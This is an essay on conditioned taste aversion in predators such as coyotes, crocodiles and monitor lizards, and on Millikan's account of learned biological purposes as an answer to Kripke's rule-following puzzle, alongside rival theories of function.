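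A hunting coyote sees, hears and smells a lamb before tasting it, and a piece of bait does not look or move like a lamb. The ranchers wanted the bait to stop coyotes from killing sheep, but it may have taught them only to avoid eating mutton off the ground. Garcia's hawks did learn to refuse mice on sight, but they had been fed whole mice rather than pieces of bait. Someone who controls what an animal eats and when it falls ill can predict the resulting aversion only to the extent that they know which cue the animal will associate with the illness.

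The results from farms also conflict. In *A 3-Year Evaluation of Taste Aversion Coyote Control in Saskatchewan*, Gustavson, Jowsey and Milligan report a significant reduction in the share of sheep lost to coyotes, but they could analyse only 10 of 46 herds. In *Coyote Predation on Sheep, and Control by Aversive Conditioning in Saskatchewan*, Jelinski, Rounds and Jowsey compared a year without treated baits with the following year, when 16 sites used them. They relied on interviews and postal questionnaires, and farmers who have agreed to try a method may count their losses differently afterwards. Conservation Evidence's summary of that study links the baits to lower losses, and its summary of *Field application of the conditioned taste aversion paradigm* also describes a decline in kills over time on six Californian farms.

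A randomised trial in Alberta in 1978 avoided some of these problems. Half the farms in each of four areas received treated baits. Conservation Evidence reports average losses of 5.7 lambs on the baited farms and 7.5 on the others, which was not a significant difference. With only five to eight farms in each area, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Comparing one year with the next is unreliable because losses vary even without treatment. In the two years before the trial, the farms that never received baits lost an average of 6.1 lambs in one year and 9.5 in the other. A useless treatment introduced after the worse year could have appeared to cut losses by about a third.

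*Coyotes, sheep and lithium chloride* concluded that settling the matter would require carefully controlled research in both pens and fields. The evidence establishes that lithium can make coyotes averse to a meat, but it is much weaker on whether this stops them from killing sheep.

### Teaching predators to leave toads alone

People introduced poisonous cane toads to Australia in 1935, and native predators that try to eat a large one usually die within minutes. A predator only has to refuse to swallow toads to be safe from them, even if it still attacks other prey. But an adult toad usually kills the predator before it can learn to avoid toads.

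The solution is to offer a toad that causes nausea but does not kill. O'Donnell, Webb and Shine did this in 2010 with quolls, which are small marsupial predators. *Taking the bait* cites their work among studies in which predators learned to avoid toads after eating toad flesh or a small live toad. These were laboratory studies and small field trials that tracked individual animals by radio, so they did not show whether the method could protect a whole population.

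Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024), in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, tried to teach freshwater crocodiles in north-western Australia to avoid toxic toads. They removed the heads, poison glands and internal organs of dead toads, injected the legs with lithium chloride, and hung 2,395 of these baits above the water in four gorge systems. On the first and fifth days they added chicken necks, to check whether the crocodiles were just getting full. At one isolated group of pools, crocodiles took 96% of the toads and 92% of the chicken on the first day, and 26% of the toads and 76% of the chicken on the fifth.

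The crocodiles had clearly learned to avoid something about the baits. To find out whether this aversion protected them from live toads, Ward-Fear and colleagues also counted dead crocodiles. Their best figures come from Danggu, a gorge that toads reached in 2019, and Roundwater, a nearby group of pools where the researchers put out no baits. The percentages are shares of the estimated local crocodile population.

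| Year | Deaths at Danggu | Deaths at Roundwater |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60 (33%) | no figure |
| 2020 | 63 (30%) | 6 (20%) |
| 2021 (baits at Danggu in September and October) | 12, of which 3 after baiting (1.5%) | 8 (40%) |
| 2022 | 21 (11%) | 8 (36%) |

Ward-Fear and colleagues say that deaths fell by 95% immediately after baiting, a figure that compares the last weeks of the 2021 season with the whole of 2020. In 2022, the first complete season after baiting, the death rate was a little under two-thirds lower than in 2020. This is still a large improvement, and Roundwater had none. But deaths usually begin in July, and only nine crocodiles had died at Danggu in 2021 by the time baiting ended, so the decline may have started before the baits could have caused it.

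At two other sites, eight crocodiles died before and during baiting in 2021, and none died afterwards or in 2022. Toads had only just arrived there, and neither site had a similar unbaited site for comparison, so nobody knows how many crocodiles would have died without the baits.

The effect also wore off. When the researchers returned to one gorge in 2022, the crocodiles again took many baits at first but stopped sooner than they had the year before, probably because some had lost the aversion and relearned it quickly. Crocodiles kept taking baits for longer in places that others could reach from elsewhere in the river, presumably because untrained animals kept arriving.

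The same team released toad eggs, tadpoles and very young toads, which carry less poison, to train yellow-spotted monitors, a large lizard species, and Ward-Fear and colleagues report similar success. This avoids the problem in the coyote programmes, because a lizard that falls ill after eating a young toad learns from the animal it needs to avoid. Training with a substitute may be less dependable. *Choose your meals carefully* mentions yellow-spotted monitors that learned to avoid toad-flesh sausages but later ate toads, either because the aversion had faded or because it was never consistent.

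### Other explanations in the field

Ward-Fear and colleagues could not identify individual crocodiles, so they do not know whether the animals that ate baits were the ones that survived. They also concede that the crocodiles might have learned to avoid only salted toad, which they could have tested by hanging an untreated toad beside the other baits. They argue against this possibility because crocodiles swallow prey quickly and are used to brackish water, and the lower death rate does suggest that the aversion extended to live toads. But they had only one well-documented baited site and one unbaited site, and the unbaited one held only about 20 crocodiles. Any other difference between the two sites could have affected the result. They chose this design partly on ethical grounds, because leaving more sites unbaited would probably have let more crocodiles die.

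Predators may also come to avoid toads without a training programme. *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey* compared crocodiles in places with and without toads. The crocodiles took toad and chicken baits equally often where there were no toads, but mostly refused the toad baits where toads had lived for less than eight years. Some of the crocodiles that refused may have learned from a mild poisoning. Others may never have been inclined to eat toads, and outlived those that were. Some monitors are disinclined to eat toads even before toads arrive, since about 40% of those tested in areas without toads refused a toad's leg but readily ate other food.

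A field survey of survivors cannot show whether a refusal is a learned goal or the result of selection, but experiments on captured animals can help. *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion* describes tests of rainbowfish that had spent months in captivity, some from waters with cane toads and some from waters without them. Before any contact with toad tadpoles in the experiment, the fish from toad waters attacked fewer of them. They were also warier of harmless native tadpoles. After a few days of direct experience with toad tadpoles, the fish from the other waters attacked them just as rarely. The fish from toad waters had brought their caution from the wild, through earlier experience, inheritance or both.

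## Millikan's argument that learned rules are biological purposes

Millikan's 1990 paper is mainly about language, and the rat that avoids soap is one step in its argument. She was responding to a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein's writings and published in 1982, about what makes it true that someone means addition by the word "plus". She argues that to mean something is to have a purpose, that human purposes are biological purposes like the heart's, and that an animal can acquire new biological purposes by learning. If she is right, the rat that refuses soap is meeting a standard as well as doing what its past has disposed it to do.

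### Plus and quus

Suppose that a woman has never added 68 and 57, and that every number she has added so far was below 57. She answers 125 and says that this is what "plus" has always required. Kripke imagines a sceptic who suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, "quus":

- If x and y are both less than 57, x quus y = x + y.
- Otherwise, x quus y = 5.

Her past sums fit quus as well as they fit plus, and if she meant quus, she should now answer 5. The suggestion that she meant quus is absurd, but the sceptic only asks which fact about her makes it false.

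Her past answers can't settle which operation she meant, since infinitely many operations agree with any finite list of sums. If she once gave herself instructions for adding, the sceptic can reinterpret those too, along with any further instructions that explain them. A mental picture doesn't help either. If she applies "green" to whatever is the same colour as a remembered sample, the sceptic can ask what she meant by "same colour".

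A more promising candidate is her disposition to say 125, and not 5, if someone asked. Kripke objects that people are disposed to make mistakes in arithmetic, and that some numbers are too large for any brain to add. Including her disposition to correct herself doesn't help, because people can also correct themselves wrongly, as Millikan admits she often does when adding long columns of figures.

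A more general problem lies behind these two. If meaning plus were just being disposed to give certain answers, whatever the woman was disposed to answer would be correct, and she could never make a mistake. Kripke compares "+" with a sign "\*" to which someone attaches no particular meaning. Faced with "68 \* 57", this person might blurt out a number at random. If his brain works by ordinary cause and effect, he is disposed to give a particular number, but his answer is neither right nor wrong.

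The coin agent raised a milder version of the puzzle, and moving the coin helped to settle it. If Kripke is right, no such test could settle what a person means, because even a complete list of what she would do in every situation would leave out what she ought to do.

Millikan thought that there was a fact about what a person means and that Kripke had looked for it in the wrong place. On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein concluded that there is no such fact, only a community whose members mostly agree and correct one another when they don't.

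### Meaning as a kind of purpose

Millikan first treats meaning as purpose. To mean addition by "plus" is to have the purpose of following the rule for addition, and a mistake is a failure to achieve that purpose. Someone can have a purpose however often they are disposed to fail at it, so purposes can distinguish what a person should do from what they would do, which dispositions alone could not.

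But the woman cannot have this purpose only by stating it to herself, because the statement would need interpreting and the regress would start again. Some purposes must therefore be "unexpressed", meaning that nobody represents them. Millikan distinguishes three ways of conforming to a rule. A person's behavior can merely coincide with the rule, as the woman's has so far coincided with quus. She can follow a rule that she has stated to herself. Or she can have an unexpressed purpose of following the rule and succeed, which Millikan calls having a *competence*.

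Hearts and eyelids show what an unexpressed purpose might be. A heart is for pumping blood, though no heart represents this. Millikan had worked out a general theory of such purposes in her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, under the name "proper functions". Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, gives a shorter version. Roughly, a thing has the function of doing F if it meets either of two conditions:

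1. It is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did.
2. Some device that has the function of doing F produced it, and in those circumstances the device normally gets F done by producing things of this kind.

A heart meets the first condition. A learned behaviour can meet the second, which gives it what Millikan calls a *derived* proper function.

Both conditions concern a thing's history rather than what it can do now. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, and a mating display that attracts nobody is still a mating display. Theories that define a thing's function by its present abilities struggle with such cases, because a broken thing lacks those abilities. Oddly, Millikan's theory also implies that if scattered molecules came together by chance to form an exact double of a living person, the double's heart would pump blood,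 but pumping blood would not be its function. She accepts this, and compares the double to fool's gold, which has the usual signs of gold without being gold.

### The hoverfly's rules

To show how an animal can follow one rule rather than another without thinking about rules, Millikan uses the male hoverfly. He spends much of the day hovering in one spot, ready to dart after any female that passes. The biologists Collett and Land found that he does not fly straight at her but turns away and accelerates along a line that will meet her path. Females are all about the same size, so he first sees them at about the same distance, 0.7 metres. They cruise at about 8 metres per second, and he always accelerates at about 30 to 35 metres per second squared. The turn he needs therefore depends only on where her image falls on his eye and how fast it is moving:

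turn = angle of the image − (angular velocity of the image ÷ 10) ± 180°

In Millikan's example, the image is 60 degrees off centre and moves at 100 degrees per second. That gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, so he turns 130 degrees away from the side on which he sees her, as the minus sign indicates. (Adding 180 instead gives 230 degrees the other way, which leaves him facing the same direction.) Turning away works because an image that moves so slowly at such close range belongs to a female flying almost straight at him. He sets off ahead of her and she catches up.

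Millikan calls this a *proximal* rule because it concerns the male hoverfly's response to a stimulus at the surface of his body. He inherits a mechanism that makes him turn this way, and the mechanism spread because such turns brought his ancestors to females. Conforming to the rule is therefore one of his biological purposes. His darting about also attracts predators, but this is not a purpose of the mechanism because it did not help the mechanism spread. A blind male still has the purpose, although he has no disposition to conform. If a gust of wind blows him round to the correct angle, his movement coincides with the rule but shows no competence.

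He also has a *distal* purpose, which concerns his effect on the world: "If you see a female, catch it." Turning by the formula is his means of catching her. He fails to catch her much more often than he fails to follow the formula, because success depends on the wind, on her size and speed, and perhaps on her willingness. Catching her is still a purpose however often he fails, just as a sperm's tail is for reaching an egg even though very few sperm reach one.

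Chemero, in a review of Millikan's *White Queen Psychology and Other Essays for Alice*, explains the distinction between proximal and distal rules with bacteria that contain magnetic particles. Their proximal rule is to move towards a nearby magnetic source, and their distal rule is to move towards water with less oxygen, because oxygen is poisonous to them. An experimenter can use an electromagnet to make them follow the proximal rule but break the distal one.

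Millikan then constructs a version of quus for the hoverfly. In her example, no female has ever passed a male at an angle that made her image move at between 500 and 510 degrees per second in one particular direction. Under the "quoverfly" rule, a male should turn by the formula except in that range, where he should do nothing. This rule fits every past successful chase, but Millikan argues that the exception never helped a male catch a female. The rule without the exception explains the ancestors' success just as well.

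She also considers a fly whose dispositions fit the quoverfly rule. Suppose the eye's structure gives every male a blind spot for images in that range. Normal males would then conform perfectly to the quoverfly rule, but doing so would not be their purpose, because sitting still while a female went by never helped an ancestor to reproduce. They would be following the formula imperfectly.

The opposite mistake is to make the rule too broad. Males dart after birds, pebbles and anything else of about the right apparent size, so "chase everything that flies by" describes their behavior very accurately. But males left descendants only through chases that ended with a female. A male chasing a distant bird follows the proximal rule without achieving the rule's purpose.

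| Rule | How well the male conforms | A biological purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Turn by the formula | Reliably, if he is healthy | Yes |
| If you see a female, catch it | Often fails | Yes |
| Turn by the formula, except between 500 and 510 degrees per second | Perfectly, if he has the blind spot | No |
| Chase everything of the right apparent size that flies by | Very reliably | No |

A biologist who only recorded what males do would find the last two rules more accurate than the second. Millikan takes this to show that purposes differ from dispositions, a distinction needed to answer Kripke.

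### From illness to a rule about soap

The hoverfly is born with his rule, whereas people learn to add. Millikan brings in the rat to show that an animal can also have a biological purpose that it learned. Her argument has three steps:

1. The rat has an inborn rule: if illness follows a meal, never again eat anything with that taste.
2. This rat ate soap and then became ill.
3. It must therefore not eat anything that tastes like soap.

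The third line is the derived rule. It follows logically from the other two, so a rat whose purpose is to follow the inborn rule acquires the purpose of avoiding soap as soon as it falls ill. Likewise, the hoverfly's general rule, together with an image at 60 degrees moving at 100 degrees per second, gives him the purpose of turning 130 degrees. Perhaps no hoverfly has ever been in exactly that position and no other rat has ever been ill after eating soap. The purpose may be new to the species, but it is still biological. The main difference between the two animals is that the rat has to learn before it can comply.

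This explains how a laboratory rat could have the purpose of avoiding saccharin even though none of its ancestors gained anything by avoiding it. Selection favoured the inborn rule because rats that followed it tended not to eat poison, and avoiding poison is the distal rule in this case. In the terms of the 1984 theory, the learning mechanism has the function of protecting the rat from poison. It normally does this by producing aversions, so each aversion has a derived function.

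Millikan's inborn rule is simpler than the one the experiments suggest, but her argument does not depend on the details, because any inborn rule combined with an event will yield some derived rule. The exact requirements of the inborn rule do affect which purpose the rat acquires, and therefore whether the rats that avoided sugar water mainly in one place had half failed at their purpose or fully achieved it.

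The argument also covers mechanisms less specialised than the rat's. Millikan considers the older view that all animals learn by the same general principles of reward. If that were true, someone would have to explain how those principles had helped animals survive. The explanation would have to show how the animals' ways of grouping stimuli and actions led them, often enough, to reliable causes of reward, and how reward was connected with their well-being. It could then be applied to a single animal to work out what it was trying to learn and what its learned behaviour was for.

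### Purposes that do no good

A derived purpose can be useless. Suppose that soap is harmless to rats and that an intestinal infection caused the illness. The rat still became ill after eating soap, so the derived rule still follows. Avoiding soap is now one of the rat's purposes, although it does nothing to keep the rat from being poisoned.

An acquired purpose can even be fatal. A rat that falls ill after eating corn acquires the purpose of avoiding corn, and if there is nothing else to eat, it will starve. Millikan compares this to a hoverfly that darts after a bird that would otherwise not have noticed it, and gets eaten. In each case the animal follows its inborn rule in circumstances where doing so kills it.

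She still counts these as purposes because a purpose depends on how it came about, not on whether it helps. The inborn rule spread because it helped rats often enough. It was not limited to cases where the food had caused the illness, because rats cannot tell which cases those are. A rat that refuses harmless saccharin therefore complies with its derived rule. It does not break the rule against eating poison, but refusing the saccharin does nothing to serve that rule.

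Her strangest example is a circus poodle that rides a bicycle. Dogs inherit ways of learning whatever skills will get them dinner in their surroundings, and this dog's surroundings include a circus. Balancing on the bicycle is therefore one of its biological purposes, even though no dog's ancestors rode bicycles and most people would call the trick unnatural. The audience's laughter is only a side effect for the dog, so causing it is not one of the dog's biological purposes.

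If so many odd behaviours are purposes, we need a way to tell which effects of learning are not. Millikan proposes a test in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*. An outcome belongs to a thing's design if it follows logically from what selection favoured, but not if the design merely causes it. Her digestive system is designed to digest chocolate mousse because mousse is food, even though selection never favoured digesting mousse specifically. By contrast, she imagines a man called William who, whenever he wants to impress someone, insults them by belittling their achievements beside his own. He does this so regularly that his friends could predict it, but insulting people is not one of his purposes. The soap rule passes the test because it is an instance of the general rule.

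### Human intentions

Human beings form concepts, act on reasoning and learn new ways to learn, so their behaviour is much harder to trace back to inborn rules. Millikan argues that tracing it back must be possible in principle because people, however inventive, have a finite number of inborn mechanisms that work on a finite number of principles. She calls the rules that humans have as biological purposes "*Homo sapiens* rules".

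Millikan concludes that an ordinary intention is a kind of biological purpose. The human apparatus of belief, desire and inference exists to form intentions and carry them out. If intentions were not biological purposes, it would do this only as a by-product of something nature designed for another purpose, and she asks what that purpose could be. People who form an explicit intention mentally represent what they intend to do. Their biological purpose is to let that representation guide them in a certain way, and the regress stops because they do not have to represent this purpose as well.

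Millikan argues that what a person means by "plus" depends on her schooling in arithmetic and on the inborn rules by which people form concepts, just as the rat's purpose depends on its illness and its inborn rule about tastes. People with similar brains and schooling will therefore mean the same thing by the word. Getting some sums wrong, or being unable to add very large numbers, doesn't change what she means, just as a blind spot doesn't change the hoverfly's rule.

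The paper extends this argument to truth. Michael Dummett and Hilary Putnam had argued that understanding a sentence must consist in knowing when one's evidence entitles one to assert it, because nothing else could show up in how people use language. Millikan answers that rules about evidence are proximal, and that people follow them as a means of following a distal rule, such as saying "It is snowing in Atlanta" only when it is snowing in Atlanta. Two speakers can follow the same distal rule by different proximal ones. A male housefly also aims to catch females, but tracks them instead of plotting an interception as the hoverfly does. Similarly, Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, spoke English without the evidence of sight and sound that most speakers use. Chemero writes that this part of the paper convinced him of a theory he had previously thought impossible, one that explains truth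 as correspondence with the world using only natural facts.

### Does reproductive success pick out one rule?

Millikan's argument depends heavily on the claim that hoverflies caught females *because* they followed the simple formula. Yablo (2011), in *Naturalistic Reduction*, asks why the quoverfly rule does not also explain their success, and says the argument needs strong claims about what "really" explains that success.

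Millikan replies that an explanation should leave out anything that can be dropped without weakening it. Her coat keeps her warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is fur-lined and red. The quoverfly rule's exception should be left out for the same reason as the coat's colour.

Millikan admits this assumes the exception really is an addition to a simpler rule. Nelson Goodman had shown how to question such assumptions with the invented word "grue", which applies to green things up to some date and to blue things after it. To someone who treated grue as a basic property, "green" would be the complicated word. Millikan assumes, without arguing for it, that natural properties like green really differ from artificial ones like grue. She says Goodman's puzzle is about how anyone can know which properties are natural, whereas Kripke's is about what meaning consists in, and she set out to solve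 only Kripke's.

This is a fair division of labour, but it makes her solution depend on there being natural properties. A sceptic who denies that there are any can bring quus back. Such a sceptic would also have to stop saying that hearts spread because they pump blood, rather than because they pump blood until some future date, so biology already relies on this assumption. The rat example also depends on it, because the rule against eating what tastes like soap is only definite if there is a fact about which tastes are alike, and Kripke's sceptic could treat "same taste" as he treated "same colour". Millikan would presumably say that the relevant likeness is the one that explains how past rats avoided poison.

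Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, discusses a different objection, which Karen Neander made in 1995. Neander asked why the hoverfly's distal rule should stop at "female". Males left descendants only if they caught fertile females that survived long enough to lay eggs. Millikan's reasoning therefore seems to imply that a male makes a mistake if it catches an infertile female, or catches a female just before a bat eats her.

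The same difficulty arises in the other direction. A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, including pellets from an air gun. It does this to catch flies, and it catches flies to get food, so all three descriptions help explain how its ancestors survived. Bergman reports Manolo Martínez's way of framing the choice among them. The signals in the frog's brain will be true more often if they mean "small dark moving thing", but a true signal will be worth more to the frog if it means "food".

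In a footnote to the 1990 paper, Millikan replies that only the rule about catching females would appear in the most immediate explanation of what the male's turning mechanism normally does. Bergman reports that she later added the condition that the animal must be able to detect whatever its signal is about. Martínez answered that animals can, in the relevant sense, detect even very specific conditions. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan concedes that there is probably no principled way to choose between "fly", "nutrition" and particular protein molecules, but she considers this a local vagueness that does not spread to everything else an animal does or thinks. Bergman goes further and argues that such vagueness is real and does not harm a theory of this kind.

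This objection is a smaller problem for Millikan's account of purposes than for her account of meaning. She already gives the hoverfly two purposes at once, and a chain of purposes just means that the fly can succeed at one and fail at the next. The chain also doesn't bring back the quoverfly rule, because ignoring images in one narrow range is not a step towards anything. Having several contents is more awkward for a thought or a sentence, since it could then be true on one and false on another.

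### Are flies and rats good models for people?

Kripke expected the woman to find the fact about what she means in her own mind, since she seems to know directly that she means plus. Facts about evolution don't help her do that. Fowke (2009), in *Rule-Following, Meaning, and Thinking about Thought*, argues that Millikan may have explained how intentions can have a definite content, but not how people are aware of that content. A hoverfly follows his rule without knowing it, and Millikan's account does not explain how humans came to be different.

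Millikan rejects Kripke's requirement. She argues that whatever comes before the mind needs interpreting, so a person cannot simply find meaning there. In her 1989 paper, she adds that philosophers have long assumed that people have full access to their own intentions, and that to her knowledge nobody has ever argued for this.

Fowke agrees with Millikan that people do not know what they mean just by meaning it, but thinks that she then needs to explain how they know it at all. Fowke compares thinking with walking. Most people can walk, and can say that they put one foot in front of the other, without knowing the mechanics. A theory of the mechanics would not explain how they came to have that everyday understanding. This objection points to a gap in Millikan's account but does not refute it, and Fowke describes the criticisms as far from decisive.

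Millikan's extension of the argument from rats to arithmetic has a more serious weakness. In the soap example, she states the inborn rule and the event, so anyone can check that the derived rule follows from them. She says only that the inborn rules behind "plus" are probably very abstract, and she leaves psychologists to discover them. Until someone does, nobody can check that these rules yield addition rather than another operation that gives the same answer for every sum in school textbooks.

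Millikan answers people who ask how she knows that we don't all mean quus. If we did, she says, the word "plus" would mean quus, and "we all mean plus" would be the correct way to say so. This shows that nobody could catch themselves misreporting what they mean, but not that they mean addition. Her case for addition rests on the analogy with the hoverfly and the rat, and on her argument that intentions could hardly be anything other than biological purposes.

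Her account of the rat does not depend on that analogy. It needs only an inborn rule that spread because of what it did for earlier rats, an event to which the rule applies, and the principle that purposes come from history. Matthen points out in *Millikan's Historical Kinds* that this principle is disputed.

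## Whether learned purposes are normative

In a note to *Truth Rules and Hoverflies*, Millikan says that evolutionary history does all the work of explaining how a standard can apply to what an animal does. Other philosophers think that the animal's own learning can do this work, or that only its present workings matter, or that biology has no need of such standards. They also mean different things by "normative", so it helps to separate three claims about a rat that has learned to avoid corn:

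- *The purpose can be missed.* The rat falls short of a standard if it eats corn.
- *The rat is mistaken when it misses the purpose.* The rat itself gets something wrong, as a person does who takes a fox for a cat.
- *Someone has a reason to fulfil the purpose.* Having the purpose counts in favour of avoiding corn.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) treats having a function and having a goal as two different ways of being subject to a standard. He contrasts glaciers, which are subject to no standard, with hearts, which can pump well or badly. A heart that stops pumping has failed, but it has not made a mistake, and Butlin does not count it as an agent.

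Few of the philosophers in this debate claim that a biological purpose gives anyone a reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, those who explain meaning by biological functions regard the norms involved as descriptive, mindful of David Hume's warning against deriving an "ought" from an "is". The pineal gland's function is to secrete melatonin, and a damaged gland can fail to do so, but nothing follows about what anyone ought to do. Similarly, a rat starving beside a bowl of corn could have the purpose of avoiding the corn without having a reason to avoid it. The main disagreement is about whether the rat can fail and whether it can be mistaken.

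### Purposes from the animal's own learning

Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that an animal acts, in the full sense, only if learning has given its behaviour a certain structure. In Butlin's presentation, there are three conditions:

1. Some internal state of the animal goes along with a feature of its surroundings.
2. The animal learns to behave in a certain way when it is in that state.
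3. It learns this partly because the state goes along with that feature.

Suppose a bird's visual system enters a particular state when a red pellet is in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at some red pellets and finds that they taste good. Because the visual state goes along with red pellets, learning then connects it to pecking. Dretske says that the state now represents red pellets, and even that being in this state amounts to the bird thinking that a red pellet is in front of it.

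Learned functions make mistakes possible. In Dretske's sense, a state *indicates* red pellets only when a red pellet is there, so nothing can indicate falsely. But a state that learning has recruited to indicate red pellets keeps that function even when it fails to do so. If a red glass bead sets off the same state in a bird, the bird pecks at the bead and is wrong about what it is.

Millikan derives the standard for the bird's pecking from the inborn rules by which its ancestors learned to feed, while Dretske holds that the bird's own experience of pellets is enough to set it. Daniel Dennett objected that evolution or an engineer could also connect an internal state with a behaviour, and asked why only learning should count. One answer is that plants and thermostats would otherwise be agents. Dretske discusses the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer.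 Something inside the plant must track the season, but it would be odd to say that thought governs the change.

Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying and suggests that an agent should have some independence from the information that went into its original make-up. This would explain why learning matters for agency, but it does not show that a standard requires learning, since an inherited connection can also fail to do what it evolved to do. Butlin also thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet, because some image-recognition programs meet them. Butlin therefore adds that an agent must learn to act for the sake of what its actions make possible later.

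Nicholas Shea, in a theory published in 2018, treats learning as one of several processes that can give behaviour a function. He requires two things of an outcome. It must be *robust*, meaning that the animal produces it in response to different inputs and under different conditions. A squirrel raiding a bird feeder, for example, gets to the nuts despite the wind, a slip on the branch and a collar meant to keep squirrels off. Some process must also have *stabilised* the outcome, so that the animal produces it now partly because of what it led to in the past. Natural selection does this over generations, and feedback does it within a lifetime. An outcome can also stabilise behaviour simply by keeping the animal alive to behave that way again. (Shea allows deliberate design as an alternative to stabilisation.)

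In Shea's view, when a child learns to clap because a parent smiles, this feedback gives the clapping the function of making the parent smile, regardless of how humans evolved. Similarly, when a rat learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centres of its own brain, the lever-pressing acquires a new function, even though it doesn't help the rat survive or breed.

Shea agrees with Millikan that evolution sometimes gives a learned behaviour a precise function. An infant who learns to recognise a new face probably uses a mechanism that evolved for keeping track of people by their faces, so the function of the new ability is to track that particular person. But many kinds of learning are much more general. The evolved function of learning by association is only to pick up useful patterns, which does little to determine what any particular association is for. Shea thinks the individual's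 history of feedback has to determine the rest.

Millikan also uses the individual's history, since her rat must have eaten soap and fallen ill. But for her, these events create a purpose only because an inherited rule applies to them, while for Shea feedback can create a purpose without one. Even philosophers who rely on natural selection often give more weight to its recent history. A penguin's flippers are not for flying, although its distant ancestors' forelimbs were. Shea goes further and counts what has recently happened to one animal.

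Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, instead broadens the idea of selection. On the traditional selected-effects account, a trait has a function because of what earlier traits of its kind did to help their bearers reproduce. Garson says that a function can also come from *differential retention*, in which some members of a population outlast others. For example, an animal in a box might run, jump or pull a lever. If only pulling the lever brings food, the animal pulls it more often and runs and jumps less. Garson counts this as a selection process that can give lever-pulling a function new to the species. Differential retention also applies to connections between neurons, which do not reproduce but can outlast other connections because of what they do.

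A theory that counts persistence as selection needs some way to avoid giving functions to rocks. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. But a small rock on a stream bed may stay where it is because it holds a larger rock in place above it, and this is hardly its function. Garson requires a population, which excludes a rock that competes with nothing. Shea lists the processes that can give a thing a function, which is less elegant but makes it clear why the rock has none.

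### Standards that need no selection history

Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, look for standards in how a living system keeps itself going now. The liver, lungs and veins can survive only if the heart pumps blood, and the heart also depends on them. On this *organisational* view, pumping blood is the heart's function because the rest of the body relies on it. The body's needs also determine how fast the heart should pump, so the right rate changes with circumstances. Neither the function nor the right rate depends on what hearts did for the animal's ancestors.

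Barandiaran and Rama extend the idea to behaviour. A habit can maintain itself, because each time an animal acts on it, the animal strengthens the nerves and muscles behind it and sometimes arranges its surroundings to make the habit easier to repeat. They cite work including a 2014 paper by Matthew Egbert and Barandiaran for the idea that even a single habit has a basic kind of norm. But they compare a lone habit to a parasite. A fuller norm arises only when many habits depend on one another, because acting on one can then help or damage the rest.

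They set three requirements for goal-directed behaviour. The animal must begin an action in relation to a goal, adjust it to disturbances or try another way, and end it in a way that makes sense given the goal. It might register success and move on, keep trying, or give up. In their view, an error is a failure of coordination among the animal's goals and practised ways of acting.

Their main example is the *A-not-B error*, which the psychologist Jean Piaget studied in infants. An adult repeatedly hides a toy in one place, A, and the infant finds it there. When the adult then hides the toy in a second place, B, while the infant watches, the infant still searches at A. Barandiaran and Rama argue that infants who do this meet their requirements for goal-directed behaviour, and that the error comes from a conflict within the infant's network of goals and practised actions. The infant has practised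 reaching for A, but doing so no longer gets the toy.

This explains how a learner could fail by a standard of its own, without asking what infants' ancestors gained by finding things. It is less clear why the reach is at fault. If the standard is only that the infant's goals and habits should fit together, losing interest in the toy would remove the conflict just as well as reaching for B. A defender could answer that much more of the infant's behaviour depends on getting what it looks for than on reaching for A. The standard would then depend on how the infant's habits are connected, which is much harder to observe than where it reaches.

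Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, define a function as a regular contribution that a type of trait makes to an organism's goals. The goals they name are survival, development, reproduction and helping others. A mutation might let a bacterium digest a new kind of sugar. On the selected-effects account, the new ability has no function until selection has favoured it, which Dong and Piccinini find implausible if it is already keeping the bacterium alive. On their *goal-contribution* account, it can have a function straight away.

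On Dong and Piccinini's account, a trait's contribution has to be regular, which excludes lucky accidents. In their example, a man with a headache goes out to buy painkillers and so escapes a bomb that destroys his office, but saving people from bombs is not a function of headaches. A trait malfunctions if it fails to contribute at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation. Slower digestion during hard exercise is not a malfunction, because the muscles need the blood. Dong and Piccinini consider their account largely compatible with the organisational view, since a body that maintains and produces itself is surviving and developing.

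Shea objects to basing functions on what an outcome is likely to do for an animal. Almost any behaviour would help in some circumstances, so there would be too many functions. Shea also argues that a benefit that has not happened yet cannot explain why the animal behaves as it does. Dong and Piccinini partly answer the first objection by requiring regular contributions. The second counts against them only if a function has to explain why a trait exists. The bacterium's new ability is useful from the first day, but that does not explain how the bacterium acquired it.

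### A creature with no past

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of him. This copy, called Swampman, would talk and behave just as Davidson did. *What really lives in the swamp* sets out the argument many have drawn from this case: Swampman gives thoughtful answers to questions, so he must represent the world, and he has no history of selection, so representation cannot require one.

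Millikan accepts that such a double would have no functions. Shea has to accept that something similar is true of the double, but only for a short time after it is created. He imagines two monkeys created in the same way, one that reaches accurately for grapes and one that always reaches 15 degrees too far to the right. At first, he says, neither is getting anything right or wrong. But the accurate monkey soon eats some grapes, which strengthens its way of reaching and keeps it alive. From then on, it has a standard it can fail to meet. Shea offers such stories to show what his theory implies and does not treat intuitions about them as evidence.

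The same lightning could produce a copy of the rat that avoids corn. The copy would refuse corn just as firmly, although it had never been ill and had no ancestors. On Millikan's account, refusing corn would not be one of its purposes. On Shea's, it would have no purposes at first but would acquire some as it found food and learned from the results. On the organisational view, standards would apply to its heart and its behaviour immediately, because it would have to keep itself alive like any other rat. Dong and Piccinini assign functions to types of trait that contribute regularly, and it is unclear whether the copy's parts belong to the same types as those of ordinary rats.

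### Which outcome counts as success?

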